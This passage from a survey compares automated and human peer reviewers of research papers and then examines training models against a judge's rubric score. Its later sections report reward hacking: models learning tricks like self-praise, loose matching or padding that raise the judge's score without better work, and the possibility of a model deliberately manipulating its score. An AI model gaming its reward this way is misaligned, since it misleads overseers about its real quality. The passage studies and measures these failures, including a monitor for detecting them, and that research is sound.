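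Checking the error rates would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models were practically tied and the difference in the judge's performance on them was within the margin of error. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler therefore recommends publishing each system's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when they are low or differ between systems. This removes much of the saving expected from sharing labels, since somebody has to label work from both systems to find out whether sharing is safe. Training a system against the reviewer's score can also increase the excess, so labels collected before training may no longer apply.

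### What a corrected average leaves unrepaired

Subtracting 5 points from the pass rate shows that the reviewer probably passed about 50 reports too many, but it doesn't identify them or help the author of a sound report that failed. In the labelled sample, the researcher would have passed half of the reports that the reviewer failed, so the editor could have a person read all 80 failed reports in the new batch. The wrongly passed reports are harder to find because they are scattered among the 920 that passed.

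No correction can account for a quality that the rubric omits. If the researchers and the reviewer both pass a report because no criterion covers its fault, the measured excess for that report is zero, and every formula above still counts it as a pass.

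## How automated reviewers of research papers compare with people

Suppose an automated reviewer and a human reviewer both give the dental report 4 out of 10 and recommend rejecting it. The human objects that the study has no comparison group, and the automated reviewer objects that the abstract is too long. Their scores and decisions match, but their criticisms have nothing in common, and only the human review would help the author.

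Studies of automated reviewers therefore reach different answers partly because they compare different things.

| Comparison | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Whether the reviewer rates papers as people do | The reasons for the score |
| Accept/reject decisions | Whether its recommendation matches the conference's or journal's | How much the official decision depended on luck |
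| Individual criticisms | Whether each complaint is true and important | Faults that no reviewer raised, and the balance of the whole review |
| Readers' preferences | Which review authors or editors find more useful | False claims that the readers do not notice |

A reviewer has to weigh a paper's faults against its merits to give a score or decision. A list of criticisms can be useful without this weighing, because the author or editor can do it. This is probably one reason automated reviewers tend to look better in recent studies of criticisms and preferences than in studies of scores and decisions.

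### Matching a conference's decisions

The AI Scientist carries out machine-learning research and writes papers about it. Yamada, Lange and colleagues built an automated reviewer to judge those papers, following the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). A language model writes five reviews of a paper, then acts as the area chair (the senior researcher who weighs the reviews) and decides whether to accept the paper.

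The test of the automated reviewer used two sets of past ICLR submissions. One had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions the model could have seen in training. The other had papers from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The human baseline came from the two committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

| | Second human committee | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, 2025 |
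|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The small drop after the cutoff is within the margin of error, so memorised decisions probably explain little of the result. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the reviewer performs on a par with people. Its balanced accuracy is comparable, but it tends to err by accepting papers that the conference rejected, whereas human reviewers tend to err by rejecting papers that it accepted. If a conference received 1,000 papers and accepted 320, about ICLR's rate in 2025, a second human committee would accept about 270 at the error rates in the table. The automated reviewer would accept about 620, including some 350 that the conference rejected.

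The automated reviewer may have been lenient partly because it had no limit on how many papers it could accept, while the committees knew roughly how many they could take. Its leniency matters much less when it only compares versions of a paper-writing system, which is how Yamada and colleagues used it, than it would if an editor let it decide which papers to accept.

### A correlation of 0.15

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) oppose the use of current models as reviewers. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the same 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026 and correlated the models' scores with those of the conference's reviewers.

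| Pair of reviewers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A model and a person | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 and a person | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a person | 0.12 |
| Two people, same 60 papers | 0.14 |
| Two people, all ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

Baumann and colleagues rightly describe the agreement of 0.15 as weak, but two people agreed no better on the same papers. The figure therefore doesn't show that a model is a worse second reviewer than a person.

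The models' agreement with each other is harder to explain away. If people and models were all measuring the same quality, with unrelated errors, the expected correlation between a model and a person would be about

√(0.14 × 0.49) = 0.26

GPT-5.1 reached that value and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell well short of it. The average of 0.15 suggests that the two models were partly responding to something that people were not, though 60 papers are too few to be sure. The models also gave much higher scores than people did, with averages of 7.3 out of 10 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people.

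### Predicting decisions that the scores helped to make

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well each kind of score predicted the conference's decisions. They used official reviews, and a detector had flagged 21% of them as fully AI-generated. People had submitted the flagged reviews through the normal process, so nobody knows which models or instructions produced them, or whether the reviewers changed the scores.

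The comparison uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710.

The human scores' better predictions do not clearly show that people are better reviewers, because the area chairs had read both the human and AI reviews before making their decisions. Both kinds of score therefore influenced the decisions they were used to predict. Human scores had more opportunity to do so because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones.

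Suppose, as an extreme case, that each paper has three human reviews and one AI review, all four scores are pure noise, and the decision depends only on their average. The average of the three human scores would then have a correlation of √(3/4), or 0.87, with the overall average, compared with √(1/4), or 0.50, for the single AI score. People would appear much better than the AI at predicting decisions even though no reviewer had any skill.

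Baumann and colleagues partly address this by repeating the test on 1,850 papers with at least two human and two AI reviews each. The human AUC falls to 0.798 and the AI one rises to 0.751, so the gap shrinks from 11 points to 5. The remaining difference is larger than chance would easily produce, but the data don't show whether people are better judges or area chairs gave less weight to reviews that read as if a machine had written them.

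A fairer test needs scores that the decision-makers never saw. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) reports such a test in finance. GPT-4o reviewed papers from 2024 conferences held after its training data ended, and the researchers then tracked which ones the three leading finance journals published within two years. Among 276 papers, those that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after allowing for the authors' standing. When asked directly whether the papers had been published, GPT-4o answered that it did not know for 90% of them, so its scores were probably not based on memorized outcomes.

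The scores for correctness and clear writing were the useful ones for predicting publication. Scores for originality and significance did not predict it with either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5. Giving GPT-4o a referee guide that stresses importance did not help, and its overall score then no longer predicted publication.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Only 18 of the papers (6.5%) reached the three journals, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of originality. It also has no human comparison, because the journals keep their referees' reports confidential. The models' scores predict publication to some extent, but the study can't show whether a referee's scores would predict it better.

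### The same rubric for people and the model

In most of these comparisons, people and models did not work from the same written criteria. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, came closer by giving GPT-5 Pro the rubric used by evaluators at The Unjournal, a platform that pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. The rubric has seven criteria, each scored as a percentile from 0 to 100. The model evaluated each paper once, without web search.

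The table shows rank correlations for up to 45 papers. Each paper had about two human evaluators, and averaging their ratings makes the model look better than it is. Klotzbücher and colleagues therefore adjust the overall figure with a standard formula, which also gives the other values in the last column.

| Criterion | Two evaluators | GPT-5 Pro and the evaluators' average | Adjusted to one evaluator |
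|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

On the overall rating, the model agreed with an evaluator about as well as another evaluator did. The intervals are wide (0.13 to 0.66 for people and 0.26 to 0.70 for the unadjusted model figure), so either could be ahead. The result for advancing knowledge is surprising given the finance study, because that criterion is the closest to originality. But the two studies used different standards, and a model can agree with evaluators about which papers advance knowledge even if their opinions don't predict what a top journal will publish.

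Rank correlation also obscures GPT-5 Pro's main weakness, which is that it tended to give middling ratings to papers that people rated very high or very low. The Pearson correlation between two human evaluators' overall ratings was 0.57, but between the model's ratings and the evaluators' average it was only 0.34. The model also gave higher ratings on average, 80.6 against 74.2 from people. An editor could perhaps use it to rank ordinary papers, but would need to be careful about relying on it to pick out the very best and worst.

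Klotzbücher and colleagues then compared the written criticisms, using GPT-5.2 Pro to identify matches. GPT-5 Pro's reviews included nearly all of the experts' criticisms for some papers but missed central concerns for others. A rating close to the experts' therefore didn't guarantee that the model's review covered the same problems.

### Judging criticisms one at a time

A criticism that no human reviewer raised may be wrong, or it may be a real problem that the human reviewers missed, so someone who knows the field has to judge it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally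 significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as that reviewer. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated reviewer did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Many of the models' errors came from unfamiliarity with a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, or treating a minor issue as serious.

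The study's design probably helped the models, which were instructed to make at most five criticisms per paper. They averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer limited to five criticisms can leave out typos, which the scientists' scale treated as marginal. The result is much closer when the comparison covers the full review. GPT-5.2 then matches or exceeds the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to the project's page at CMU.

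An AI reviewer could add new criticisms for an editor who already has two human reviews. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the issues in a given human review, about the same share as another person did (25.8%), and about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart. A second AI reviewer would add less, because AI reviewers overlap more with each other than people do. On a separate measure of overlap, two AI reviewers scored 21% and two people 3%.

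Baumann and colleagues found similar repetition across different papers. In their simulation with a fixed instruction, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers. No such phrase appeared in even 1% of the official reviews flagged as AI-generated, presumably because many people had produced them using different models and instructions. An editor who uses one model with one set of instructions can expect repetitive reviews.

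### Can a model judge the criticisms too?

Studies like Kim and colleagues' are hard to repeat because they take a lot of expert time, so researchers have started to use models to grade the criticisms. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade 23,215 points from human and AI reviews of ICLR papers. To count as good, a point had to rest on correct premises and raise at least a moderate concern that a main claim, or the central evidence for it, might not hold.

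To check the grader, three experts graded 226 of the points, from seven papers. The model's good/not-good labels had an average correlation of 0.624 with an expert's, compared with 0.597 between two experts. The model also agreed with experts slightly more than they agreed with each other on each scale, such as the severity of the concern. Seven papers are too few to show that the model is better than an expert, but the result supports using it for large batches where experts would be too expensive.

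These figures cover only the grading of existing criticisms, not whether a model can find the right ones. They also don't cover the performance of PaperCritic, a small reviewer that Ryu and colleagues trained on the graded points. PaperCritic did better than leading general models at producing good points and covering those in the reference set. However, GPT-5.4 had labelled that set and also graded the main test, so its biases could have influenced both. PaperCritic kept its advantage when the researchers used a different model as the grader.

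The grader found only 27.1% of the points both correct and substantial, and judged 45.0% not sound. In the earlier study of misinformed review points, students found fault with just 15.2% of the stated weaknesses. But the newer set includes points written by a model, and points of uncertain soundness counted against the reviewer. Still, anyone who scores an automated reviewer by how many human criticisms it reproduces should first remove the bad ones.

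### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, provided an AI review for all 22,977 papers in the full review phase of its 2026 main track. The system produced the reviews in under 24 hours at less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews were clearly labeled and contained no scores or recommendations, and each paper also received at least two human reviews.

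The system examined each paper in stages:

1. It converted the PDF to text and kept both versions, so that the model could check one against the other.
2. Separate stages looked for problems with the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code to check results and search the web for related work.
3. It combined the findings into a draft review.
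4. It checked the draft for unsupported claims, missing details and conflicts with the paper, then revised it.
5. A further automated check flagged possible problems, such as a review that revealed an author's identity, and a person inspected these warnings.

To test whether the stages helped, Biswas and colleagues used a language model to insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system's reviews with reviews from a single request, using a judge model to check whether each review identified the inserted error.

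| Type of planted error | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| **All** | **43%** | **64%** |

The stages clearly helped, but the full system still caught only 64% of the errors. It also dropped some errors it had already found, since the stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the errors of that type and the final review mentioned only 45%. The test had no human reviewers, so we can't tell whether people would catch more or fewer errors, and it didn't count false alarms.

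### What authors and committee members preferred

The conference's survey received 5,834 responses about individual reviews, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The figures below are the differences between their average ratings, with positive numbers favouring the AI reviews.

| Quality of the review | Difference |
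|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests better research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews found more errors than human reviews but also made more. In written comments specific to the pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

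Respondents could see which review came from the AI system, and taking part was voluntary, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI may have influenced the ratings. The two kinds of review were also rated by different mixes of people, with committee members supplying 71% of the responses about AI reviews and authors supplying 65% of those about human reviews. Authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because an AI review could not recommend rejecting their paper.

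### Against well-paid human reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before the author sends them to a journal. These experts are a much stronger comparison group than overworked conference reviewers, who critics of such surveys can object are easy to beat. The study used every eligible rapidPeer submission, for a total of 124 submissions and 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

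Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each submission. For one, it had only the anonymised manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers. For the other, it had instructions written for an AI agent and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews without knowing which was which. Before seeing any review, it decided which topics applied to the paper, so a paper without figures could not gain or lose points on figures.

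The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. Former editors of major journals also preferred them when judging a sample of the pairs blind. King and Worthington had expected the AI to win on only some criteria.

The researchers tested two obvious explanations for the result. A judge model might favor AI-written prose, so they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. A fluent review might also impress readers with false claims, so they checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

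This is the strongest evidence so far in favour of automated reviews, but it concerns one kind of review. RapidPeer tells reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful and not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. A model can easily comment on every part of a paper, and a judge that goes through a list of topics may reward it for doing so. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the model can advise an editor on which papers to accept. King and Worthington also did not measure whether following the AI's advice improved authors' papers.

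### Why the studies conflict

Some direct comparisons favour people. In a study of *BMJ Open* articles, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment. King and Worthington summarise the study as finding that the human reports on 119 articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of ophthalmology papers, found that two models did not give a firm recommendation and concluded that nobody should use AI in its current state for reviewing.

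By contrast, two editors in a cardiology study rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria without knowing the source of each review, as King and Worthington report. The study, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), compared AI reviews with 77 human ones for 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted. It also measured agreement with the journal's final decisions, which gives human reviewers the same advantage as at ICLR because the journal's editors would normally have read the human reviews before deciding.

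| Study | Model | Human reviews | Judge | Result favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | Journal | Researchers comparing the reports | People |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Journal | Two editors, blind | AI on 5 of 7 criteria |
| Biswas and colleagues | Staged system, 2025 | Conference | Authors and committee, not blind | AI on 6 of 9 criteria |
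| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | *Nature* family | Scientists in the field | AI, for single criticisms |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Paid experts | GPT-5.5, and former editors, blind | AI on every criterion |

The age of the models explains part of the conflict. The ophthalmology study appeared in 2026 but used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, so its advice about AI "in its current state" was out of date when it was published. Newer models may also be more accurate. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study found more incorrect criticisms in the AI reviews than in the best human ones, and AAAI's respondents had a similar complaint. Claude Opus 4.8, however, made fewer incorrect claims than well-paid experts. The three studies checked for errors in different ways, so they don't measure progress precisely.

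Newer models have not improved at everything. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o at predicting publication from originality and significance, and some newer models did worse than older ones on the TASTE benchmark.

AI reviews won most clearly against those by rapidPeer's paid experts, where they should have done worst if they won only because the human reviews were careless. Differences in the quality of the human reviews therefore don't explain the pattern well. The human reviewers' task may matter more than their skill. RapidPeer's reviewers were trying to help an author revise, whereas a journal's reviewers also have to advise an editor on whether to publish.

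The choice of judge matters most for novelty and importance. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) had two human experts and two models judge 50 pairs of research questions, each with one question from a real paper and one written by GPT-5.5. When judging which question was less obvious, the experts chose the real paper's question in 78% and 56% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% of pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 52%. The experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and the two models 52%, but agreement between an expert and a model was as low as 22%.

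Both judge models tended to prefer GPT-5.5's questions, although neither came from its model family. Using a judge from another family, as King and Worthington did, is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems when the criterion is originality. Rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style doesn't solve this either, because two models can favor the same kinds of ideas as well as the same prose style. For judgments of novelty and importance, the former editors' preferences are better evidence than GPT-5.5's, even though the editors read only a sample of the pairs.

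## Training models against the reviewer's score

Researchers wrote the papers in these comparisons for human readers. But a developer who uses an automated reviewer's score to choose answers or train a model gets work that scores well for any reason, including mistakes by the reviewer.

### How selection enlarges a bias

Suppose the score is the sum of a work's true quality and an independent bias term, such as extra credit for polished prose. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for bias. The score's standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118, so its correlation with quality is 1/1.118, or 0.89. Most of the reviewers described so far have much lower correlations.

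Now the editor keeps only the top 1% of works by score. The top 1% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so these works score about 2.98. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, and it accounts for the same share of this average:

quality: 0.8 × 2.98 = 2.38

bias: 0.2 × 2.98 = 0.60, or 1.2 of its own standard deviations

The bias averages zero over all the works, but it inflates the scores of the chosen works by an average of 0.60. Selecting by score was still worthwhile, since selecting by true quality would have given an average quality of only 2.67. But the score is a poorer guide to quality among the chosen works. Within this top 1%, its correlation with quality is only 0.53.

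This is a mild case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the mild form "benign". They prove that when quality and bias are both normally distributed and quality varies more, stricter selection keeps raising quality, even though the correlation between score and quality among the chosen works shrinks towards zero.

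The outcome can be much worse if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one work in 1,000 also contains a trick that adds 5 points to its score without raising its quality, such as a sentence that the judge model mistakes for proof of quality. The correlation over all works is still 0.89.

| Works kept | Average quality without the trick | Average quality with the trick |
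|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| Top 1% | 2.38 | 2.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.01 | 0.86 |

With the trick, keeping the top 0.1% of works by score gives worse works than keeping the top 10%, because 82% of the highest-scoring works contain the trick. The editor couldn't have predicted this from the correlation between score and quality on ordinary work, which is 0.89 with or without the trick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more generally, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores.

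Training a model against the reviewer's score can produce new works, just as an author can by revising for the reviewer, whereas selection can only pick from works that already exist. Once a model has learned that a trick raises the score, it can use the trick in every answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "extremal Goodhart" for optimisation that goes beyond the range where the score and the goal were correlated.

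In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe two other ways a score can fail. Length may correlate with quality in ordinary answers because informative answers tend to be longer, but rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. A capable model might also manipulate the score deliberately, though they did not expect this from the models they tested.

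### Learning from a rubric score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a typical training procedure:

1. The model in training writes 16 answers to a question, and a judge model scores each one against that question's rubric.
2. The system compares each score with the average of the 16.
3. It adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the below-average ones less likely.
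4. It repeats this with other questions. Each adjustment is one training step, and a run has hundreds of them.

Suppose a model is learning to write reports under the editor's rubric, and the judge model counts "results may vary elsewhere" as a statement of limits. If 2 of the 16 drafts contain that sentence, each scores 1/6 higher than the same draft would without it, and the next adjustment makes the sentence more common. The procedure would reinforce a real improvement in the same way. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score this way without getting better at the task.

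Training on rubric scores can still improve a model. Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions, and compared it with a copy trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings, given without a rubric. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, which also uses rubrics. In a separate run on science questions, the rubric-trained model scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. The second gain is smaller but more convincing, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with known answers and its scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

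### A weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, measures how much of a rise in score reflects real improvement. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. In each field, one copy was trained against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other was trained against a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same.

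A reference panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge matched the panel's majority verdict 92% of the time in both medicine and science. The weak judge matched it 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers used 300 test questions to find criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They counted a new pass as incorrect if all three panel models rejected it:

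exploitation rate = weight of new passes that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new passes

If the judge newly passes criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 2, the rate is 2/6, or 33%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

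Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine under the weak judge.

The rate can rise without the model exploiting the judge more, because slower real progress also raises it. For example, if the judge gave 60 wrong new passes at every check while the number of correct ones fell from 94 to 32, the rate would rise from 39% to 65%. But the weak judge's score kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, so wrong passes were accumulating.

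Results on HealthBench were similar. The untrained model scored 21.4%. With the weak judge, the medical model reached 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, so it still scored higher than the untrained model despite exploiting its judge. With the strong judge, it peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 wrong passes, and a smaller model sorted them into three kinds. The examples here apply them to the dental report:

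- **Partial credit (36%).** The criterion asks for the number of missed appointments with and without reminders, and the judge passes a report that gives only one of them.
- **Reading between the lines (35%).** The report must say that patients were not randomly assigned. It doesn't, but the judge infers it from the description.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The report must say that reminders went out 24 hours before the appointment, and the judge accepts any discussion of timing.

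The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, with the three kinds in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first kind, but reducing the other two requires a more careful judge.

The panel members are language models too, so the researchers compared them with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured the models' accuracy with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100.

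| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the panel rejects one of that judge's passes, it is unclear which is right. The exploitation rate reported for the strong judge may therefore be an overestimate. The paper treats its rates as lower bounds because it counts a pass as exploitation only if all three panel models reject it. But each model agreed with the other two on 95–97% of verdicts, so the second and third rejections add little independent evidence. The finding about the weak judge is more secure because the experts also disagreed with that judge more often.

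### When the rubric is incomplete

The paper's second result concerns faults that no criterion covers, which even a perfectly accurate judge can't penalise. The panel compared answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the version trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

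The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 9% was on criteria that rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted material. People can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%.

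The trained model also made more false statements, mainly because it made more statements overall. When its answer to a question met more of the presence criteria, the number of false statements tended to rise, but their share of all statements did not.

Overall quality fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Absence criteria make up 23% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, which fits the explanation. But the model had not trained on those rubrics, and the questions differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the balance.

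Nobody asked people which answers they preferred, so this result depends on the panel's judgment. The panel rated named qualities, including conciseness, and had its own instructions to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it partly explains why the panel preferred the shorter answers.

An inaccurate judge and an incomplete rubric need different tests and remedies:

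| | Inaccurate judge | Incomplete rubric |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The judge passes a criterion that the work does not meet | Every verdict is right, but no criterion covers the fault |
| In the dental report | The judge accepts "available on request" as a repeatable method | The report meets every criterion but buries the findings in ten pages of repetition |
| How to detect it | People recheck the verdicts using the same rubric | People compare whole reports without the rubric |
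| What helps | A better judge, narrower criteria | New criteria, especially for faults |

In practice, the effects of the two problems add up. With the same rubrics, training with the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of the answers or exactly which bias a model is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, avoids this problem by adding a known bias. One judge model scored answers from 0 to 1, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the sum and tracked the score and the bonus separately.

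The researchers tried four features on instruction-following tasks and medical conversations. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They marked its start as the step when the bonus clearly inflated the average score and the feature had become common in top-scoring answers.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Start, instruction following | Start, medical |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | step 116 | step 91 |
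| A friendly closing | none | step 68 |
| Praise for the answer itself | step 478 | step 460 |
| A rigid three-part format | step 301 | none |

Hacking started earlier with features that good answers tended to contain, because ordinary training made those features more common. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Self-praise therefore took much longer to spread, and a developer who checked only the first 400 steps would have missed it.

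The harm also varied by bonus. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1 instead. With the bonuses for particular phrases and friendly closings, the score rose only to 44.4 and 43.2, respectively.

A bonus worth half the scale is probably larger than most natural biases. In the medical run with particular phrases, lowering the bonus to 0.3 delayed the start of hacking from step 91 to step 133 but did not prevent it. The study used only one small model, and hacking might have appeared in the other two runs with longer training. The judge that supplied the clean score may also be biased. Two of the researchers checked it on samples from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by about 0.1 on average.

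The researchers also built an AI agent that searches training logs for hacking. It can read the answers and total scores but not the bonus. The best version compared early and late answers. It found the hacking in all six test runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each point in training separately missed three of the six. Because every test run contained hacking, the study doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

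### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) tried to prevent this by randomly leaving 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the score at each step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

Suppose two answers each beat the group's average by 4 points. The first gains them all on one criterion, while the second gains 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both keep an average advantage of 2 points. But the first answer's advantage is either 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1 for the second. The noisier reward should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have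 not shown that it explains their results.

One study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the score Claude gave the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

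The table shows Claude's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model size and field | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
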